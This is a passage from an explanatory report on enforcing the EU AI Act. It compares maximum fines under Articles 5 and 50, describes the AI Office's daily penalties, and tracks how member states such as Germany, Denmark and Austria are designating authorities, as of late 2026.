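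The small mid-cap's maximum fine for a banned practice under Article 5 is 29% of its turnover and almost ten times its maximum for a missing notice under Article 50. For the software firm, the Article 5 maximum is little more than twice the Article 50 maximum.

These are upper limits, and fines must be proportionate. Authorities consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and how well the company cooperated. Because Article 50(1) concerns the agent's design, a flaw that removes 500 notices is probably one infringement, and the number of people affected would count towards its seriousness. Good test records also help, since they can show that the company looked for the flaw and acted when it found it.

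The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on the companies it supervises, for instance if they refuse an inspection. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover. For the large model company in the table, the limit would be about €2.7 million a day.

### How far enforcement has got

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, a Future of Life Institute tracker listed nine countries with both required kinds of authority, one to supervise AI systems and one to oversee the bodies that certify them. Another 12 had one of the two, a draft law or an announcement, and six had none of these.

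Germany has since passed its law. The press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) announced in July that the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, would immediately take on its central role in implementing the Act. This probably raises the count to at least ten, but an authority that has been designated may not be working yet. In November, the regulator's *Frequently Asked Questions* still said it was preparing to supervise the listed high-risk uses.

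Denmark is harder to classify. The tracker lists a 2025 Danish law designating the Agency for Digital Government, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had no national supervisor. Both could be right if the law doesn't cover the transparency rules, which had just begun to apply.

The duties in Article 50 apply even where a member state has no market surveillance authority, but people there have nowhere obvious to complain. In June, Austria had an AI help desk but no such authority. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state, but this usually takes a long time. The AI Office also has limited staff, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises.

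No Article 50 case appears to have become public by early December 2026, though an authority may have opened one without announcing it. The Commission's first formal requests under its new powers concerned safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Article 50 had applied for only a few weeks when those requests were made, and the marking duty for older systems began only on 2 December. Companies could still face action later, because the AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to act against those it supervises, far longer than most of them will keep their logs.
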